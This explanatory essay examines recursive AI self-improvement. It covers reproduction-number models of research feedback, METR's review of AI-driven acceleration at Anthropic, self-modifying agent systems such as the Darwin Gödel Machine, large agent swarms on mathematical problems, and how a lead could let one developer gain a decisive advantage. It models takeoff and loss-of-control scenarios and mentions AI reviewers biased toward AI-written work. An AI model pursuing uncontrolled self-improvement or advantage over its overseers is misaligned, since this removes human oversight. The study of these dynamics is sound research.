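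During phase 1, it would be hard to tell how far ability will rise. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third looks limitless. A year of that pattern would multiply ability by about 310, but ability would not become infinite on any date, however long the pattern lasted. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially.

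Ord has a related worry about the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take humans. A system that stopped making mistakes on such tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

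Ord himself says that none of this makes a self-improvement loop safe. Even without further acceleration, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

### A reproduction number for research

Fermi's reactor showed that a chain reaction depends on both its reproduction number and its generation time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what the first of these would consist of in AI research. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines it as

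**R = χ × a ÷ σ**

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring, χ is the fraction of this gain that reaches a successor system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes the remaining research. Suppose a slightly better model could make research 3 per cent more productive, but half of that gain is lost to failed tests, waiting and ideas that never get into the next model, leaving 1.5 per cent. If the remaining research has become 1 per cent harder, R is 1.5 and the gain grows from round to round. If only a fifth of the gain gets through, R is 0.6 and the effect dies away.

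Jones's equation fits into this formula. If every gain gets through, *a* corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R is λ ÷ β, or 1.75 for the values of 0.7 and 0.4 used above. Burtsev adds χ, which depends on the whole research organisation and can be high even when people remain involved. It is high in a laboratory whose staff quickly check and use what their AI produces, and low in one whose agents work unattended for days and deliver results that nobody can use.

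The formula doesn't include money. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its budget makes progress faster but also uses up the easy ideas faster, and R stays the same. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop sustains itself. Slow progress doesn't rule it out either, because a loop whose R has just passed 1 amplifies its gains so slowly at first that nobody could tell it from ordinary growth.

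The length of the development cycle limits what a bigger budget can do. However fast a company works, the effect of an improvement can grow at most R-fold in each cycle. If R is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month cycle, and about fivefold with a three-month cycle. A company already near the limit would gain more from shortening the cycle than from hiring.

Burtsev illustrates the model with four scenarios that differ only in *a*. He sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of the present approach to AI at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at a specified range of tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

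| Scenario | *a* | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

As Burtsev says repeatedly, these are not forecasts. He chose 24 years for the first row so that AGI would arrive in 2050, in line with recent surveys of experts, and picked the values of *a* to produce different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has measured *a*, or how steeply research gets harder. The 72 years in the first row come largely from his assumption that progress slows with the square of the distance left to the limit, which makes progress 25 times slower at the superintelligence mark than today.

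The comparison between rows tells us more than the dates do. Going from no feedback to the strongest feedback brings AGI forward by a factor of about five, but it shortens the next stage by a factor of 160. People who agree roughly on when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree completely about what happens afterwards. In the weak case, R rises just above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, yet that brief episode leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would have been. Even the rapid transition ends with R below 1, because research near the limit becomes too hard. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another episode. (Burtsev also models several developers that learn from one another, so that R for the group can exceed 1 when no member's does.)

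### Estimates of the loop's strength

Several researchers have independently reached the same threshold. Burtsev notes that Tom Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related condition using what economists call elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In their version, the loop accelerates by itself once the combined response passes 1. Researchers disagree about which side of the threshold AI research is on.

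In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from past software improvements that feedback could well outweigh diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They estimated how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles, which is λ ÷ β in Jones's equation. In a follow-up model, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6 for this ratio, centred on about 1.2. If no research effort were lost to duplication, a value of 1.2 would make each doubling take 0.89 times as long as the one before. At 3.6 it would take 0.61 times as long, a sharp acceleration, while at 0.4 it would take 2.8 times as long and the loop would quickly fade.

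The technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as current data suggest to sustain itself. If the threshold is a reproduction number of 1, the current number is about 0.1 to 0.2. Each round of improvement would then be 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the one before. Over all the rounds, feedback would add only 11 to 25 per cent to what people and money achieved without it.

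Naam expects AI to become far better than people at tasks a computer can check, such as chess, formal proofs and parts of programming. He also expects AI research to become autonomous at some point, but he doubts that autonomy would overcome diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. He says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

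Much of the gap between these estimates comes from what people assume about experiments. In the standard equation, researchers are the only input, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that doubling the number of researchers without adding computers multiplies research input by only √2 instead of 2. An exponent of 0.7 on labour then falls to 0.35. If β is 0.4, the loop drops from well above the threshold to just below it. Cleverer AI might get more out of each experiment, which would raise the exponent again, but we can't tell from the historical record by how much, because no one has run a laboratory in which labour was nearly free and computing power was fixed.

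The estimates also refer to different stages. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen once AI has automated AI research, whereas Naam reasons from what current systems achieve. A loop could be far too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough later if χ rises as people hand more of the work to AI. But β may also rise as researchers use up the easiest improvements, and past data come from years when those improvements were still available.

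According to Burtsev, existing measurements of progress can't separate the gain, the fraction that gets through and the rising difficulty. Ord adds that small differences near the threshold can greatly change the outcome, and that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because later returns may be better or worse. So 1.2 is hardly a prediction of takeoff, and Naam's factor of five to ten describes present conditions better than it describes the limits of the process.

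### How much research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rates its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full AI autonomy. At AL4, or "leads", AI does most of a task from start to finish on a brief instruction while people oversee it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude reached this level for less than 1 per cent of the measured work in February 2026 and for 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the measured areas. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

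The speed of research doesn't rise in proportion to the share of tasks automated. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly while everything else went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the actual speedup in August could have been greater than 1.35 times.

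Naam discusses OpenAI's figures on how often its models complete real research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86 per cent of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time were about 15 minutes long, and that length hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. METR had estimated three hours at the same success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own coding tasks. A fully autonomous researcher would have to complete many steps in a row. If each step had an independent 86 per cent chance of success, only 22 per cent of ten-step projects would finish without human help.

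Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times as hard as the benchmarks suggest, though he accepts that the two are not directly comparable. The flat success rate is also hard to interpret, because people tend to give a better assistant harder work. If OpenAI's staff did this, the rate could stay the same while the models improved considerably.

Success rates on separate tasks also don't measure whether the finished research is good. If agents did all the engineering for a paper but experts rejected the result, the agents would have high capability but a low χ in Burtsev's terms, since a rejected paper adds nothing to the next model. The same agents might still save those experts a lot of time as assistants.

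### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far comes from METR. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's next report, from August, together with the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

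For the investigation, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their main findings at length. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

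METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate as about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant rather than by working alone, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

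According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. METR's staff are more guarded. They saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but they weren't confident in their view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times during the investigation.

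There are good reasons to treat the doubling with caution. Anthropic's index consists of tasks with checkable answers, on which models may improve faster than they do elsewhere, and the company's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also says its estimate could be too low, partly because more automation may speed up progress further. Outsiders can't weigh these points, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for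 access to their models.

Employees reported much larger effects than METR did. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The true figure affects whether the loop sustains itself. If a twelvefold increase in effective labour only doubled the pace of progress, λ would be about 0.28, and with β at 0.4 the loop would fade. If the real increase in labour was threefold, the same doubling would put λ at about 0.63, and the loop would sustain itself at the same β.

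METR's doubling doesn't show which case holds, because it compares only two periods, and the reproduction number depends on whether each further gain brings another at least as large. AI assistants could double the pace of research once without speeding it up any further. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during the investigation, even if that growth had not accelerated, while the standard equation describes what a loop could do with a fixed supply. The evidence supports a strong effect of AI on research and makes Naam's estimate of a very weak loop harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that a loop could keep accelerating without more computers.

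A second, faster doubling of the pace would be stronger evidence, particularly if computing power had grown slowly in the meantime. Ord suggests that governments might also require companies to report their generation times. According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. If each had helped to build the next, a generation would already take only one or two months. But training runs can overlap, and the dates don't show how much each model contributed to the next.

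## What evolving programs and large groups of agents have achieved

Each round of Anthropic's improvement loop involves training a new model, which takes months and happens mostly out of public view. Researchers have also built smaller loops that complete a round within hours, and have published how they work. These smaller systems combine self-improvement with competition. The language model that proposes changes to the code can partly predict what will help, but improvement still comes from trying many variants and keeping the best.

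### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer code, in May 2025. The user describes a problem, writes a simple program that solves it badly, and supplies an evaluator that gives any program a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

1. **Proposal.** The system takes some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which writes altered versions.
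2. **Test.** The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
3. **Retention.** The highest-scoring programs that also work correctly go into a database, which supplies the parents for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Unlike copying errors in RNA, these mutations depend on the code's purpose. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the retention step can also preserve variety. For example, the system may divide its programs into separate populations, called islands, so that the descendants of one early success don't crowd out all the other programs.

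Google has used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to its machines, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also sped up an important routine in Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The routine must have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time.

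Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so a saving that AlphaEvolve finds in Gemini's training feeds back into AlphaEvolve. But a 1 per cent saving shortens a three-month training run by less than a day. Daily.dev's summary of a Google DeepMind update lists later uses, including circuit designs for Google's next AI chips and doubling the speed at which the payments company Klarna trains one of its models. The companies produced these figures themselves and chose which tasks to report.

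The loop also needs a lot of human work before it starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to state their goals and score the results. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw AlphaEvolve's results. Rebuilding the loop itself has been easier for other researchers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

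### A program that edits itself

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves the programs people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

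The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to become parents, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.

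A run of 80 new agents took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. SWE-bench has problems from real software projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
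| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The two Polyglot rows show why the evaluator needs fresh tasks. The best agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 16.5 on the full set, so some of the apparent progress was luck or a close fit to those 50 tasks. Most of it was real, though, and carried over to other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, without seeing any of those tasks during the search.

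The evolved agents had better tools and methods. They could view part of a file instead of all of it and make small, exact edits. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. In one, the original agent made all the changes and improved agents made none. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad change made all the later ones harder. The full system beat both. Two of its best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only the top-scoring agent would have abandoned that line.

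The first ablation is the better evidence for a self-improvement loop, since it suggests that better coding agents also made better changes to themselves. But the underlying language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run), the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents never changed. The experiment therefore covers only the software around a model, which Ord lists as the part with the shortest rounds and, by itself, limited room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that the model's ability limits their system, and leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. Progress continued over 80 agents, but that doesn't show that it sped up.

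### Successors that change more of the loop

Researchers soon began to change parts of the system that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by rating each agent's "clade", meaning the agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests but its descendants pass only 10 of 40, while agent B passes four of ten and its descendants pass 26 of 40. A has the better score on its own, but B's clade has passed 60 per cent of its tests and A's only 32 per cent, so B is the more promising parent. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task instead of between rounds.

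*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that HyperAgents, another 2026 system, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. HyperAgents also extends the method beyond coding. The self-modification procedure is no longer fixed, but all these systems still rely on an evaluator that people chose beforehand.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator change as well. Most of the team is at the University of Cambridge, with others at companies including the chip maker NVIDIA. The method is named after a Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place, which biologists use as an image for species that must keep adapting because their competitors do. The method is meant to keep improvement from stalling. As University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* explains, once an agent has learned everything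 a fixed test can detect, further changes don't raise its score.

Each member of the archive contains an agent that does a task and an evaluator that judges such work, for example a coder and a code reviewer. The search runs in periods called epochs. During an epoch, the same evaluator judges every agent, so scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on work for which the correct verdict is already known, such as code changes that a project's maintainers accepted or rejected. If a new evaluator does better than the current one, it takes over at the end of the epoch, and the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

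Iacob and colleagues mainly compare their search with one that combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine and HyperAgents but keeps its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting, which gives the model less time to think. They then tested the best agents on tasks that neither search had seen.

| Effort setting in the final test | Astra with a simple standard setup | Best agent, fixed evaluator | Best agent, evolving evaluator |
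|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two searches found about equally good agents for the same amount of computing until the one with the fixed evaluator stopped improving, while the one with the evolving evaluator continued. The benefit of the evolving evaluator shrank with more reasoning time, from 13 points over plain Astra at low effort to less than 3 at high effort. A long search therefore improved scores about as much as raising the effort setting, though the evolved agent was then cheaper to run.

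Results in other fields were mixed. On Polyglot, the method scored 71.7 per cent, compared with 69.9 for the fixed evaluator, and used fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In another test, agents wrote the rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. When the search made a walking task harder over time, it produced robots that could also learn to jump in all five runs, compared with three of five when the task stayed fixed.

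For proofs in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best agent scored 4.33 out of 7 and the fixed-evaluator agent 3.73. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. A hand-designed system scored 4.07 and earned full marks more often than either agent.

The largest gain was in writing scientific papers, where no automatic test of quality exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 38.8 per cent from the new method, with about the same amount of search. With five times as much search, the figure rose only to 40.5 per cent. One reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 86 per cent. No human reviewed any of the papers, so their actual quality is unknown.

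Iacob and colleagues found a related fault in the fixed-evaluator reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They corrected it by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate and still agreed with the known verdicts 80 per cent of the time. The reward is crude, however, because some of the papers it counts as mistakes may have deserved acceptance.

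The Red Queen method therefore lets the evaluator improve, but still judges it against fixed verdicts from people or tests. The language models and the program that runs the search also stay the same. The University of Cambridge reports that a cheaper model can do much of the work. In one paper-reviewing experiment, using an open NVIDIA model for part of the search came close to the original result at about a thirteenth of the token cost. Nicholas Lane, one of the researchers, called this a narrow result and warned against overstating it.

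### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The evolving programs above used modest numbers of agents, and even five times as much search sometimes helped little. In September 2026, OpenAI tried far more agents on a problem that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased system had proved that a singularity can form.

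OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and they produced a result after about 50 hours. It then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that this larger group exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That averages 270 messages per agent, or about three an hour. Another AI model took 17 more hours to translate the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

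In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex then shrinks and spins ever faster. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* notes that the official problem allows such a force.

Mathematicians mostly believe the result, but the written proof has problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes researchers who found the 166-page paper nearly unreadable. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which shows that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. In one lemma, a step on the way to the main result, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the computer's check of the code can't guarantee that the paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according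 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the singularity forms without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

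The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that its steps are valid. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he does not yet fully understand.

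These results show that current systems can do mathematics of the highest difficulty, but not how much the number of agents mattered. The Navier–Stokes agents together did 880,000 hours of work, about a century for one agent, in less than four days. But the model was also new, and the field was ready for this result. Martin Hairer, one of the mathematicians NPR interviewed, said everyone expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. Alpöge and Buckmaster had already used language models to solve a related problem about the Euler equations in August, building on several years of work by two other mathematicians. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, someone would have to give the same problem to 100 copies of the same model for a year, about the same total agent time.

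### Solving problems sooner and solving harder ones

In October 2026, Ramez Naam followed his argument about weak self-improvement loops with a survey of what large groups of agents achieve. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster. But he thinks they do much less to help AI solve harder problems, and that these gains in difficulty shrink very quickly or stop.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer. A single agent will typically need about 1,000 attempts, one after another. A thousand agents working at the same time have a 63 per cent chance of success in the first round, and 10,000 are almost certain to succeed. But if a harder problem has a one in a million chance per attempt, 10,000 agents have only a 1 per cent chance in each round. If the problem needs an idea that the model can never produce,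 no number of agents will solve it.

The checker is essential. If agents vote instead, adding more of them can make the group more likely to choose a wrong answer. For example, if 40 per cent of attempts give the right answer and 45 per cent give the same wrong one, a large group will almost always choose the wrong one.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that a coding model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent, about 3.5 times as many, with 250 attempts. The extra attempts helped because automatic tests could identify the repairs that worked. In fields without such tests, choosing among answers by vote or by a model's rating brought almost no further gain after a few hundred attempts.

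The best results of large groups have come in mathematics and programming, partly because work in those fields can be checked automatically. Lean rejects a false step in a proof no matter how many agents propose it. In most other research, someone has to judge which of 10,000 proposals is worth following, and the AI paper reviewers show how unreliable automatic judgement can be.

### What the growth models assume

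The models of self-improvement in the last section depend on λ, which measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. Naam points out that some well-known models use very generous values. In an illustration by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This implies a λ of about 1.4, as if each additional researcher made the others more productive.

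By contrast, in the experiments that Naam considers clearest, gains from larger groups were logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount. The table shows what different assumptions imply if one agent produces one unit of research.

| Assumption | 100 agents | A billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the agents multiplies output by 2.6 (Chan and colleagues) | 570 | 2.5 trillion |
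| Doubling the agents doubles output (Eth and Davidson's illustration) | 100 | 1 billion |
| λ is 0.7 | 25 | 2 million |
| Each doubling adds one unit | 7.6 | 31 |

Logarithmic returns would make it very hard for a self-improvement loop to sustain itself by adding agents. Going from one agent to two would double output, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise it by only 7 per cent. If each doubling of software efficiency made the next one 20 per cent harder to find, progress at a laboratory with 10,000 agents would slow even though the number of agents kept doubling.

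Naam also cites internal OpenAI figures showing that tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the increase in tokens had caused the increase in experiments, λ would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as much AI work. But OpenAI's researchers also need computers to run experiments on, and they may have used many of the tokens to improve each experiment.

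The comparison also has a more basic weakness, because many of the experiments measure how many hard problems a group can solve, while λ measures how fast research progresses. A laboratory working on thousands of separate, moderately difficult improvements could speed up almost in proportion to its number of agents, even if the group never solved a problem that a single agent couldn't. So if test scores grow logarithmically with the number of agents, that doesn't imply that research progress does too. The logarithmic scores matter most if AI research depends on a few very hard ideas, and Naam does expect a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs. He also says he would have liked more data.

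Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished the survey on his blog, isn't sure how much swarms matter, since the underlying models keep improving with or without them. If each new model is ten times as likely to come up with a difficult idea on a given attempt, it helps as much as using ten times as many agents.

### Agents that specialise and share what they find

Naam's argument is weakest where agents do more than repeat one another's attempts. Agents that divide up a problem and build on each other's partial results can reach answers that none of them would have found alone, whereas copies that vote can only choose among answers they already have. OpenAI's system worked more like the first kind. According to The Brighter Side of News, it organised its agents into groups that could communicate, and the agents could also run code. The gains in Lo and Zhao's model also come from building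 each round on the best variant of the last.

Whether a group of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of group. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a group with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of group did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Research includes both kinds of work, in proportions that vary by field.

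Better organisation could also change the returns over time. People have spent centuries learning how to run laboratories, journals and large companies, while large groups of AI agents have existed for only a few years. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models leave out the ability to use many researchers at once. The models allow each extra researcher to add less than the last, but they assume that a large enough workforce can still keep progress accelerating. If some work has to happen in order, that assumption fails until someone finds a way to divide that work up. Epoch AI still thinks automated research will probably lead to explosive growth, but says the timing depends on how fast the workforce grows and how fast the ability to use many researchers at once improves.

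Economists usually assume that doubling the number of scientists less than doubles progress, even though scientists specialise and share their findings. AI agents can exchange results faster than people can, but 10,000 copies of one model have had the same training and tend to think of the same things, unlike 10,000 scientists with different backgrounds. A group that uses several models might find more, and those models would usually come from different companies.

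## Do gains stay with one developer or spread?

A group of agents that uses models from several companies needs other companies to keep up with the leader. Whether they do depends on how fast the leader improves, how many months ahead it is, and how fast they can copy it.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If ability doubles every D months, a developer that is L months ahead of a rival is 2^(L/D) times as capable. The table shows how large an advantage a four-month lead gives at different doubling times, and how short the lead would have to become for the advantage to stay at its original size.

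| Ability doubles every | Advantage from a four-month lead | Lead that gives an advantage of 1.26 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 4 months |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 1 month |
| 1 month | 16 times | 10 days |

In a local takeoff, one developer becomes more capable than all the others combined. If capabilities added up, a leader with 1.26 units would have less than two rivals with one unit each, while a leader with 16 units would have more than fifteen such rivals combined. Nobody knows whether being 16 times as capable as each rival would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

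Copying can stop a lead from growing. Suppose two developers start with equal ability, but the leader doubles its ability every month while its rival, working alone, takes two months. The gap widens by half a doubling a month, so the leader is 64 times as capable after a year. If the rival also copies a quarter of the gap, measured in doublings, each month, the gap settles at two doublings, which leaves the leader four times as capable. At that point, copying gains the rival half a doubling a month, which offsets the half it would otherwise lose.

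If research at both laboratories became four times as fast but copying did not, the leader's advantage would settle at eight doublings, or 256 times. If copying sped up as much as research, the advantage would stay at two doublings, or four times. Christiano's expectation that gains will be shared therefore depends on copying keeping pace with research. AI could speed up copying, since agents that do research can also work out how a rival got its results, but they would still have to wait for training runs and new data centres.

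### How sharing can speed up everyone

Spillover, the part of one developer's improvement that makes others more productive, affects the speed of the whole industry as well as the gaps within it. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to several developers by listing how much of each developer's gain returns to itself and how much reaches each of the others. He divides each figure by how quickly research gets harder for the developer that receives the gain. The reproduction number of the whole network is the factor by which gains grow per round once their division among the developers has settled. (Mathematicians call it the spectral radius of the matrix.)

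In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each return 0.8 of any gain to themselves and pass 0.4 to the other. A gain of one unit starts in laboratory A.

| Round | A with no links | A when linked to B | B when linked to A | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.73 |
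| 4 | 0.41 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 2.07 |

Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.8, so the gain dies away, but together they reach 1.2 and the gain grows. The gain ends up almost evenly divided between them, even though laboratory A made the original improvement.

Sharing raises the pair's number only if gains flow both ways. If B copied A but A learned nothing from B, the number would be 0.8, the same as for either laboratory alone. A follower that only copies can stay close to the leader without making the industry's loop any stronger. When both laboratories return the same share to themselves, the pair's number is that share plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If A passed 0.4 to B and got 0.1 back, the result would be 0.8 + √0.04, or exactly 1.

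Laboratories watch their competitors, share scientific results and software, hire from the same pool of people, and sometimes use the same models. Burtsev compares three ways of organising an industry with three developers. All three start from his "weak supercriticality" case, in which a single developer reaches AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence 11.8 years later.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before a gain helps research | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
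|---|---|---|---|---|
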